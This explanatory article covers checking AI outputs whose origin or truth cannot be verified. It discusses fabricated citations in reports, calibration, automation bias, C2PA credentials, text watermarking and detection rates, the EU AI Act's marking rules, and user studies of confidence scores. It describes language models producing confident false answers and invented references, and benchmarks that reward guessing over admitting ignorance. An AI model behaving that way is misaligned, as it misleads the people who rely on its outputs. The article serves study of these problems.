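# Human–AI collaboration when the origin and truth of outputs cannot be verified

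## What does it mean that an AI output cannot be verified?

Human–AI collaboration is work in which a person and an AI system both contribute to a result, such as a report, a diagnosis or a piece of software. Much of it now uses large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Verifying an output means establishing that it is right, using evidence that does not depend on the system that produced it. The person who has to use an output often cannot verify it, or cannot do so in time.

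Suppose a manager in a regional health service must recommend by tomorrow whether to fund home visits to elderly patients. This afternoon she asked an AI system to summarize the research. The summary ran to eight pages with 40 references and concluded that home visits cut hospital admissions by about a fifth and would save the region money within two years.

She needs two hours, at three minutes a title, to check whether the 40 references exist. Checking whether each article supports the sentence that cites it is a separate task that would take her 20 hours, at half an hour an article. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on AI tools for research groups, credits the CiteTracer framework of Li and colleagues with distinguishing these two checks. Even after both, she would not know whether the conclusion is right, because 40 real and fairly reported studies can still be a poor guide to her own region.

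### Where an output came from and whether it is right

The provenance of an output is where it came from: which person or system made it, who changed it and how, and which sources its claims rest on. Provenance is a separate question from truth, because an output can be true or false whether or not its provenance is known.

An output can have a known origin and be true. The manager has the same AI system add up a column of clinic visits, and her spreadsheet gives the same total.

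An output can have a known origin and still be false. In June 2026 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents that it had published under its own name. The Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organisations had objected that its statements about them were untrue, as Constantin reported in *KPMG pulled its AI report* (2026).

An output of unknown origin can be true. Suppose an unsigned note in a shared folder gives 8,051 as the product of 83 and 97. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing who or what wrote the note.

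Readers can find an error in a text without knowing whether a person or an AI made it. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, rejected 15 of the 89 sources in a report on AI in African agriculture by the consulting firm Accenture and researchers at IE University in Madrid. According to Dagens PS's *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen*, a Swedish news article, GPTZero concedes that its analysis does not prove that AI wrote the text. Accenture blames human error and, in a statement that appears in TechRadar's *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, denies that there is any evidence of AI hallucination. That dispute may never end, but readers can check the report's ranking of Ghana against its source. The report places Ghana 47th in a 2023 index of governments' readiness for AI, while the index itself places Ghana 141st.

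Knowing a text's provenance helps readers identify who is answerable for it, and the source's past record can be a reason to check it more or less. But watermarks (statistical patterns in generated content) and content credentials (signed records attached to a file) are evidence only of origin. A perfect watermark detector would show the manager that an AI system wrote her summary, which she already knows, but not whether the summary is accurate.

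The requirement that evidence be independent of the system is easy to break by accident. The Guardian's Australian edition found at least 39 submissions to parliamentary inquiries with references that appear not to exist, according to the Egyptian outlet Shorouk News. One reference named a psychologist at the University of Queensland. She found that a Google AI service treated the invented study as real and summarised it, so someone who checked the reference through that service would have been reassured.

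### Three reasons why verification fails

Some outputs cannot be verified yet, however much skill or money is available. The two-year saving in the manager's summary is a forecast, and the evidence for or against it will not exist for two years. A new research claim is in much the same position until somebody repeats the study. Before deciding, the manager can still check the past admission figures behind the forecast, or fund the visits in one district for six months and measure the results.

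In other cases the answer exists, but the person checking the output cannot get the evidence. The organisations in the KPMG report could check its statements against their own records, but an outside reader could not. A person may also have the evidence but lack the expertise to judge it. For example, a manager without statistical training may read an entire trial report and not notice that the comparison group was sicker to begin with.

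In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that, across four large collections of scientific papers, senior authors whose papers cited non-existent references had between 27.4% and 73.2% fewer earlier publications than comparable authors. This fits this account, because newcomers know the literature less well and so find an invented title harder to spot. But they may also use AI tools more, so the gap does not measure the effect of expertise alone. Reach is often the easiest obstacle to change, since a colleague with the right training, a journal subscription or a phone call to the organisation concerned may be enough.

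The last reason is that verifying an output can take more time, skill and money than the output is worth. Twenty hours of reading is reasonable before a region commits millions to home visits, but not for a paragraph in the staff newsletter. The manager can reduce the work, for instance by asking for the exact passage behind each claim, as long as she then looks the passage up in the original. She can also read only the articles that the conclusion depends on. If there are six of these among the 40, reading them takes three hours.

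References are among the easier AI outputs to verify. Zhao and colleagues chose to study them because a cited work either exists or does not, whereas testing ordinary claims means extracting them from long texts, retrieving evidence and judging each one. Their audit covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. A first automatic search matched 95.1% of them, and after further cleaning 1.54% remained unmatched before a final search in Google Scholar. A failed search does not prove that a reference was invented, because some unmatched references contain formatting errors or cite works that the databases do not index. Such failures occurred before language models existed, so Zhao and colleagues counted only the rise above the earlier level and estimated that 146,932 references were invented in 2025. This method estimates the total but does not identify which references were invented.

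### Reliance and its errors

Reliance is acting on an AI output. If the manager pastes the conclusion into her recommendation, she relies on it, whatever she thinks of it. The distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on automation. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and argues that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may not have time to switch it on, and the manager may use a summary she distrusts because she is short of time before a meeting.

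Appropriate reliance means accepting outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. If 38 of the references are genuine and two are invented, the manager relies on the list appropriately by keeping the 38 and removing the two.

Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Underreliance means rejecting correct outputs, as when operators in paper mills refused automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Trying to avoid one error can cause the other. A manager who throws away all eight pages after finding two invented references avoids accepting a wrong conclusion, but she loses a useful one if the conclusion was sound.

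Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. Suppose the manager has an evaluation of an earlier home-visit scheme in her region, which found no fall in admissions. She shows automation bias if she sets the evaluation aside merely because the AI system produced a different figure. This habit of judgement leads to overreliance when the machine's figure is wrong.

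A hallucination is a fluent AI output that is false or has no support. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of fabricated citations at the AI conference NeurIPS, includes a citation to an article on avatar-based interaction by "John Smith and Jane Doe". The citation gives a real journal's name, a volume and page numbers, but that volume contains no such article. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing education, counts a reference as hallucinated only if it contains verifiably fabricated bibliographic details, so a correct reference with a missing venue does not qualify. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a *Lancet* study by Topaz and colleagues that found a fabricated reference in about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026, up from about one in 2,828 in 2023.

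Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers turn out right. A system that attaches 80% confidence to each of 100 answers is well calibrated at that level if about 80 of them are correct. If only 55 are correct, it is overconfident. Calibration describes a set of answers, so even a perfectly calibrated system leaves the manager not knowing which 20 are wrong. (Lee and See use the same word for something else, the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do.)

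### Why fluent text gives few cues to its accuracy

A reader who cannot check a text can still judge it by its wording. When people wrote all reports, orderly prose and exact references took effort and some knowledge of the subject, so they were weak evidence of care. Language models produce both whether or not the content is right.

AI outputs can sound confident even when they are wrong, partly because of how models are trained. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers train a model to generate a plausible continuation of a text, and that when the model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation is still fluent and confident in tone. Later training on human preferences can add to the problem, because people do not always prefer the true answer.

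Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most evaluations give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores higher than admitting ignorance however small *p* is. If a wrong answer instead lost three points, a guess would average *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points and would beat "I don't know" only when *p* was above 75%. For this reason, they want the field to change how it scores its main benchmarks.

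Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured how often the wording of wrong answers signals uncertainty. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), asking each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. Across both forms, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might".

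Hedges did carry some information, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Sadi and colleagues measured how well wording separates right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. The AUROC was 0.56, where chance would give 0.50. They ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings or with reasoning switched off, so the error rates can't be used to estimate those of the strongest systems of 2026, and it is an open question how far the result on wording extends to those systems.

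Some of the missing information may exist inside the model. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But the manager reads sentences with no probabilities attached.

A familiar author name is also weak evidence that a reference is real. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, the consulting firm cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers in a health-care report for a Canadian province. Zhao and colleagues found that when invented references name real scientists, those scientists have on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references. They also found that invented references are mostly scattered thinly among real ones, so a manager who looks up three of a report's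 40 references and finds all three has learned little about the other 37.

### Control rooms and expert systems

People had difficulty supervising machines they could not fully check before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants, where designers automate a process because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to monitor whether the machine is doing it properly. The computer works faster and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a weak basis for overruling it, and so the monitor, in Bainbridge's words, "has been given an impossible task."

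Bainbridge also observed that skills fade without practice. The first operators of automated plants drew on what they had learned from running them by hand, but later generations would not have that experience. The same could happen with literature summaries. A manager who has spent years reading trials may sense that a reduction of a fifth is too large, while a successor who has read only summaries has less to compare it with. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, but a well-written paragraph with an invented reference does not.

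Two years later Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies*, discussed computer programs that offer solutions to experts, such as a proposed diagnosis. In the usual design, the user supplies data, receives a solution and accepts or rejects it. The user remains responsible for the outcome and may in principle overrule the machine, but Woods doubted that this authority was real in practice. When the consequences of wrongly overruling the machine are too serious, users stop overruling it and in effect hand over the decision. Others protect themselves by always finding grounds to reject its answer. Woods called this a double-bind of responsibility and authority. He considered having users work out their own solution and compare it with the machine's, but noted that this would mean doing the same job twice. He also pointed out that little was known about how much expertise a person needs to recognise a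 wrong output.

Employers still describe the human reviewer's role in much the same terms. Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026), an article that draws on an industry panel for business students, describes organisations that require a "human in the loop" who reviews AI output, answers for it and has the authority to overturn it. The article calls this arrangement "easier said than done."

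## What can be learned about where an output came from?

A reviewer who cannot tell whether a text is right may still try to find out who or what produced it. Suppose a home-care company that wants the region's contract sends the health-service manager a three-page account of a pilot scheme, with a photograph of a nurse. The account names no author, and the manager wants to know whether someone at the company wrote it from records or an AI system produced it from a short instruction.

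A photograph may carry content credentials, and text may carry a watermark. If the text has no watermark, a reader can still run software that estimates from its style whether an AI wrote it.

### Content credentials

Content credentials, the signed records attached to files, follow an open standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera manufacturers and photo-editing programs use the same standard as AI companies, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), an explainer from the company that makes the Claude models. Making and checking a credential takes four steps:

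1. The camera or program that makes the file records how it did so, for example which tool created the image and which edits followed.
2. It computes a hash of the image data and adds it to the record. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
3. It signs the record with a private key. An attached certificate names the organisation that holds the key.
4. Whoever receives the file can use a checking program to compute the hash again, test the signature and see whether a recognised authority issued the certificate.

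A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed the credential's statements and that nobody has altered the image data since, but not that the statements are true. If the credential records that a certain camera took the photograph in May, the manager has good evidence that the image came from that camera. The signature would be just as valid if the photograph showed an actor posing as the nurse at the company director's front door.

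AI companies sign the files their own systems produce. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that Claude attaches a credential to supported file types, such as PNG and JPEG, and that anyone can check for it with a free tool. The credential shows that Claude processed the file, but Claude may only have converted a file that someone else made.

Credentials are easy to lose because they are stored in the file's metadata, which is separate from the image itself. Anthropic lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ordinary events that remove them. The manager would then have a photograph without a credential and couldn't tell whether it ever had one.

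OpenAI's images carry both C2PA metadata and SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind that is embedded in the image itself. OpenAI says it uses both because metadata can hold more information, while a watermark can help preserve a signal when the image moves elsewhere. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a public tool that checks images for both signals, and the company extended it to audio in July. The tool covers only content from OpenAI's own products, and OpenAI warns that it may miss some of that content if the signal has degraded or is absent.

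### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so it remains when someone copies a paragraph from a file into an email, while the file's metadata is lost. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme simple enough to follow by hand.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The watermarking software changes this procedure as follows:

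1. It takes the token just written and uses it, together with a rule that only the key holder knows, to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list makes up a fixed share of the vocabulary, called γ.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, so the model picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would.
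4. At the next position, the software makes new lists from the new token.

Readers do not notice the pattern because the lists keep changing. The word "grey" might be green after "and" but red after "was".

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version in which the model may never use a red token. This makes detection very easy but damages the text. For example, the model could not write "Obama" after "Barack" if that token was red. The bonus avoids this because a nearly certain token keeps the highest score whether it is green or red.

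A detector needs the text and the rule, but not the model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and compares the count with what chance would give. In an unmarked text of T tokens, about γT should be green. If g is the number that actually are, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the green-token count exceeds the chance level. If γ = 0.5 and 65% of the tokens in a marked text are green, a 200-token text has 130 green tokens where chance would give 100, so z = 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. For a 50-token text, the expected count is 32.5 where chance would give 25, so z = 7.5 / 3.54, or about 2.1. The shorter text gives much weaker evidence, even though the proportion of green tokens is the same.

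| Length in tokens (65% green) | z | Chance that an unmarked text scores this high |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 | about 1 in 60 |
| 100 | 3.0 | about 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 4.2 | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 6.0 | about 1 in a billion |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at z = 4, which about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts exceed. A text with 65% green tokens must be about 178 tokens long to reach that threshold, and a 50-token text needs 40 green tokens.

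Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on 200-token passages from a small open model, with news articles as prompts. On average, 159.5 of the 200 tokens were green, and the detector found 98.4% of the passages. Most of the misses were passages in which the model had little choice of words, often because it was repeating memorised text. When they set aside the quarter of passages with the least choice, the detector found all the rest.

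Repetition can also cause false alarms. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a person who writes the name 30 times produces 30 green tokens from a single coincidence. Detectors can avoid this by counting each repeated pair only once.

### The text watermarks in use in 2026

Anthropic has watermarked the text of every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026, and it is adding the mark to older models. Its explainer describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. The method does not use green and red lists. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) explains how it works.

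SynthID-Text chooses each token by a knockout tournament. With three secret keys, for example, the software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token can enter several times. In the first round, it uses one key and the few preceding tokens to give each candidate a 0 or a 1. It then pairs the candidates, and a 1 beats a 0. If both have the same number, the software picks one at random. It uses the second key for the next round and the third for the final. The winner becomes the next token. A detector with the keys recomputes these numbers for the tokens in a text and averages them. The average is close to one half in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

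If the sentence so far is "The weather today was cold and", the eight candidates might be four copies of "grey" and four of "overcast", and the keys will influence which one is chosen. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", all eight are likely to be "Mathematica", so the tournament changes nothing. Anthropic therefore expects the mark to be weaker in factual passages and in computer code, where only one continuation may be correct.

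Few people can look for the mark. In November 2026 Anthropic's detector was in private preview, offered to eligible organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups, and to companies that must check their own Claude outputs to comply with the law. A health-service manager who wants to test a supplier's document might not qualify. Even with access, she could check only for Claude's mark, because other companies use different keys and sometimes different methods.

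Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models with SynthID since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has also open-sourced the text version, so other developers can build it into their own systems.

OpenAI announced a watermark called textGrain on 5 October 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU* reports that the company is introducing it for ChatGPT users in the European Union, while developers elsewhere can switch it on for certain models. OpenAI limits its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. It says this is partly because the watermark is weak in some cases, including very short passages, mathematical answers and translated text.

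*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes a method that combines the randomness of red and green lists with an earlier technique that leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged on average. The earlier technique tends to give identical answers to identical prompts. OpenAI's developers can avoid this by limiting how much of the model's unpredictability the watermark uses, but this makes the watermark harder to detect.

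Desmarais's *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules* reports that OpenAI set the textGrain detector to wrongly flag about one in 100 unmarked passages. In tests on answers to psychology questions, the detector found the mark in about 80% of passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of passages of 400 tokens. In a separate evaluation of 400-token passages, detection fell from 92% to 66% when a tenth of the words had changed, and to 17% when up to a quarter had changed, which could easily happen when a careful colleague edits the text.

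Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, many of a detector's flags can be wrong if few passages carry the watermark. Suppose an organisation checks 1,000 passages of 200 tokens, of which 100 carry the watermark. The detector finds about 80 of them and wrongly flags about nine of the other 900, so about one flag in ten is wrong. If only ten passages carry the watermark, the detector finds about eight and wrongly flags about ten, so more than half of the flags are wrong. The organisation can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before it flags a passage, but the detector will then miss more of the short watermarked passages.

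It is also hard for outsiders to confirm that a company marks its text at all. Desyatirikov tried to do so for Claude without the key, using a published test. He asked the model thousands of times to finish a sentence with one of four words, then checked whether its preferences changed with the digits just before the answer, as they would with a watermark. The test detected the watermark in a small model that he had marked himself, but it detected none in ten set-ups on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says it marks.

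In a redesigned test, the share of Fable's answers that used the favourite word varied by 57 percentage points depending on the digits, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic did not yet list as marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the plan Desyatirikov had fixed in advance. An unmarked open model also varied by 59 points in the same test. The best evidence came in November, after Anthropic had listed Claude Sonnet 5 as marked. On the same prompts, that model's variation had risen from 12 points to 47, with no refusals. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation, but only Anthropic's detector could confirm that the text carries one.

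Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such change when Desyatirikov tested it again on 8 November, although he read Anthropic's list as including it by then. *New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what* (2026), an article in the Californian student newspaper New University, dates the marking of that model to 16 November. If the later date is right, the model was not yet marked when he tested it.

### Detectors that judge unmarked text by its style

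Other companies sell detectors that need no key and can examine text from any source. A developer typically collects texts by people and texts by AI systems, then trains a program to tell the two apart. The program scores each new text, and the developer chooses the score above which a text counts as AI-written. According to Anthropic's explainer, such software can pick up habits such as frequent use of the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and of the word "quietly".

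People use these phrases too, so a style detector's false-alarm rate depends on who wrote the texts. Its developer has to measure the rate on samples of human writing, and the result may not hold for writers unlike those in the samples. A watermark test's false-alarm rate depends mainly on the random lists or numbers that the key produces, which are unrelated to a writer's style, so the designer can calculate it in advance, as in the table above.

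The difference can be large. New University cites a 2023 Stanford study in which earlier detectors flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated, probably because people writing in a second language use more common words and simpler sentences, which also makes their text more predictable. The figure is too old to serve as an error rate for the detectors on sale in 2026, but it is still a good reason not to apply an average rate to everyone, particularly in a health service where many staff write in a second language.

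The manager can measure the false-alarm rate for her own organisation quite easily by running a detector on, say, 300 reports that her staff wrote before language models existed. Every flag would be a mistake, so six flags would suggest a rate of about 2% for writers like these. The miss rate is harder to measure, because it depends on which AI system produced a text, what instructions the system had and how much somebody edited the result.

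Someone accused because of a detector's result, including a watermark detector's, may be unable to repeat the test. Simon Cole, a criminology professor who studies forensic science, told New University that not having access to the detector could be a problem for the accused, and that courts should demand independent evidence of its accuracy.

### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

The companies introduced their text watermarks in 2026 largely because of European law. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts one duty on the companies that supply AI systems, called providers, and another on the organisations that publish the systems' output.

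Providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, but the law does not prescribe a method. Interia's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów*, a Polish news report that quotes the country's digital ministry, says providers may use metadata, watermarks or other techniques that are effective, reliable and in keeping with the state of the art. Tools that only assist with standard editing, such as spelling correction, are exempt if they do not substantially change the text or its meaning. The European Commission also points to exemptions for source code and for communication solely between computer systems.

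Publishers must put a visible label on deepfakes (realistic but artificial images, audio or video) and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest. They need not label such text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, though text that meets both conditions can still be wrong. If the health service published the AI summary of research on home visits on its website, it would probably have to label the page, unless an editor had reviewed the summary and taken responsibility for it.

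These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing on the regulation that amended the Act in July, reports that a new Article 111(4) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. Dagens PS's *2 december* attributes the same date to the European Parliament and lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot among the services concerned. Interia reported that the transition period ended on that day. Providers do not have to mark material generated before August, so a great deal of unmarked AI text will stay in circulation.

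The Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 June 2026 to help companies meet these duties. The Code is voluntary (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026), but the law firm Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Anthropic, which signed the Code, counts about 190 signatories.

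According to Dagens PS's summary of an analysis by another law firm, Freshfields, the Code says providers should as a rule mark images, audio and video with at least two machine-readable layers, one of which is digitally signed and time-stamped information in the file. If that information is lost, a watermark in the content can remain. For text, the Code expects a watermark in all but the shortest passages. This exception is consistent with how z is calculated, because a two-line reply would contain too little evidence of a watermark to be worth checking.

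Desmarais notes that the law sets no clear benchmark for how well a watermark has to work, so nobody can yet say whether detecting 80% of 200-token passages is enough. Enforcement depends on national authorities. Sweden gave the task to its post and telecom agency only until the end of 2026, and Dagens PS found no mention of AI Act supervision in the instructions for the authority that will replace it. Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

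### What a mark cannot show

A watermark shows that an AI system probably chose many of the words, but not who had the ideas or did the work. Suppose a nurse writes an evaluation of a pilot scheme in Portuguese, from her own records, and asks Claude to translate it. Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the English text can carry a full watermark even though every finding is hers. A manager would be wrong to conclude from the watermark that nobody had examined any patients.

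Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's watermark can flag text that the model only proofread, which the Act exempts from marking, while a publisher may print a fully AI-written article without a label. In response to a similar concern, Anthropic says that a light edit leaves nearly all of the author's words in place, so the corrections may be too few for the detector to register. Both can be right, since people use "proofread" for anything from moving a comma to rewriting every other sentence. A mark becomes more likely as Claude replaces more words, and the detector cannot tell heavy editing from text Claude wrote from scratch.

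The opposite case is just as common. An employee might rewrite an AI-generated account of the pilot in the company's usual style, keeping each claim and figure. The detector may then find nothing, even though all the content came from the AI.

A missing watermark is not evidence that a person wrote a text. The text may be too short, or it may come from a system with a different key, a model that its developer had not yet begun to mark, or a setting in which the mark is unreliable. Somebody may also have edited or translated it. If the manager tests the company's account for Claude's watermark and finds none, she has learned very little about where it came from.

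A mark also does not identify a person. Anthropic says its watermark contains no information about the user, the user's organisation or the conversation. To find out who is responsible for the account of the pilot, the manager has to ask the company for a name, which takes one email. The answer will be more useful to her than a detector's score.

Finally, a watermark doesn't show whether a text is true. The text watermarks described here work through choices between words that would serve about equally well, such as "grey" and "overcast". The choice between "fall" and "drop" in the pilot's account can affect the watermark, but it has no bearing on whether admissions went down. The watermark is also weakest where the wording has to be exact, as with names, titles and figures, which are often what the manager most needs to check.

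Watermarks and style detectors also don't show which sources a claim rests on, although those sources are part of a text's provenance too. To identify them, the manager needs citations, and she has to look them up. If the company's account says that admissions fell by 12%, she can ask for the admission records and count the admissions.

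## What helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones?

If the admission records don't arrive before the manager's deadline, she has to judge the output from what is on her screen. AI systems can offer her a confidence score, an explanation, passages from a source, links, or a reminder to check. Researchers test these aids by showing people a mix of right and wrong AI answers and counting how many of each they accept.

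An aid that makes people accept fewer wrong answers may also make them reject right ones. A simple score that captures both effects is the share of right answers people accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. Someone who accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones scores 60 points.

These counts do not show why a person accepted an answer. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A person can check an answer and still miss the error. Nearly all of the 18 studies in their review measure reliance, but few measure doubt directly, so researchers often have to infer what happened between a person seeing an answer and deciding whether to rely on it.

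### Stated confidence

A confidence score could help the manager even if it was not perfectly calibrated. As long as wrong claims tended to score lower than right ones, she could check the low-scoring claims first.

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to study how people use such scores over time. Each player saw 60 questions, one at a time, with an AI answer and a confidence score. For each one, the player decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision and then learned the outcome. The questions had fictional premises so that nobody could look up the answers.

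The researchers simulated the AI. In its normal mode, it was right 70% of the time, with confidence scores of 45% to 85% on right answers and 20% to 55% on wrong ones. Its average score was about 57%, so it was underconfident by the strict definition of calibration, but its scores still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

A control group saw only normal answers. A second group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers with scores of at least 70%, then 45 more normal ones. This group bet about 5 cents on average and judged the AI correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group. A third group saw five right answers with low scores instead, and its bets fell less. After the five misleading scores, players in the second group earned 4.0 cents a question, compared with 4.2 in the third group and 5.2 in the control group.

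Trust recovered slowly. In a further test, players who had seen nine confident errors judged 72% of answers correctly up to the 40th question and 84% after it. Even then, they bet 5.8 cents on average, while players who had seen no such errors bet 6.8. A single confident error had no statistically detectable effect on bets. Confident mistakes in either mathematics or trivia lowered bets by 0.94 cents on the same kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other kind.

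The main groups had only about 30 people each, so these figures are rough. The players also learned immediately whether each answer was right, but the manager may not discover an error for months, if at all. Five confident mistakes in her summary might therefore not reduce her trust in the system.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice misleading confidence scores without such feedback. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, with three options for each. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence score, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

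Only 26% of participants with an overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with an underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. The AI's suggestions raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence scores were well calibrated, 7.2 points when they were too high and 6.5 points when they were too low. People with the overconfident AI accepted more wrong suggestions, and people with the underconfident AI rejected more right ones.

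In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on practice questions. About three-quarters now recognised the mismatch. With the overconfident AI, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions but rejected more right ones. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly different from the earlier 7.2. Participants had learned that the scores were too high, but they also trusted the AI's answers less, even though 70% were still right.

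Both experiments fixed the AI's answers and confidence scores in advance, so they can't show how well the stated confidence of today's models matches their accuracy. The wording of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is right, at least in the open-weight models that Sadi and colleagues tested, where hedges barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which matching a language model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy.

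The manager can measure a system's calibration herself with questions she already knows the answers to. If she collects 50 answers that the system gave with 90% confidence, about 45 should be right. If only 36 are right, bad luck is very unlikely to explain it, and she should stop treating a 90% score as a 90% chance of being right. She would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, and for each new kind of question.

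### Explanations and source passages

Organisations often use AI to read documents and fill in a table. A manager might ask for the location, method and main result of every trial of home visits, and then have to decide which entries to keep. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares three aids for making that decision.

They recruited 162 adults in the United States, none of them specialists, and showed them tables of AI answers about three articles on threatened animals. Each table had five entries: the study's location, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. On average, 30% of the entries were wrong. Participants marked each entry as correct or incorrect, and each group of 54 people had one aid:

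- The first group had the full article as a PDF, which they could search.
- The second had the three paragraphs that best matched the entry. A standard search formula called BM25, which scores text by the words it shares with a query, selected them.
- The third had an explanation of the entry from a language model.

The AI's original answers were all correct, so the researchers instructed the same model to write plausible wrong ones. One article reported that putting out food for predators cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer named the right method but gave the result as a 35% rise in breeding success.

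The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but there was a large difference in the kinds of mistakes they made. We can use each group's accuracy and acceptance rate to estimate how many wrong entries it caught. Suppose a person judges 100 entries, 30 of them wrong, and gets C right, accepts A and catches d of the wrong ones. C is the number of right entries accepted plus d, while A is the number of right entries accepted plus the 30 − d wrong ones missed. Subtracting gives C − A = 2d − 30, so d = (C − A + 30) / 2.

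| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Entries judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Entries accepted (70% were right) | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong entries caught, out of 30 (estimate) | 22 | 24 | 12 |
| Right entries rejected, out of 70 (estimate) | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Trust in the AI that filled the table (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

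People with the explanation missed about 18 of every 30 errors. They also accepted nearly every correct entry, so their overall accuracy was close to that of the other groups. If the manager's table had 100 entries, she would finish soonest with the explanations, but about 18 wrong entries would go into her report.

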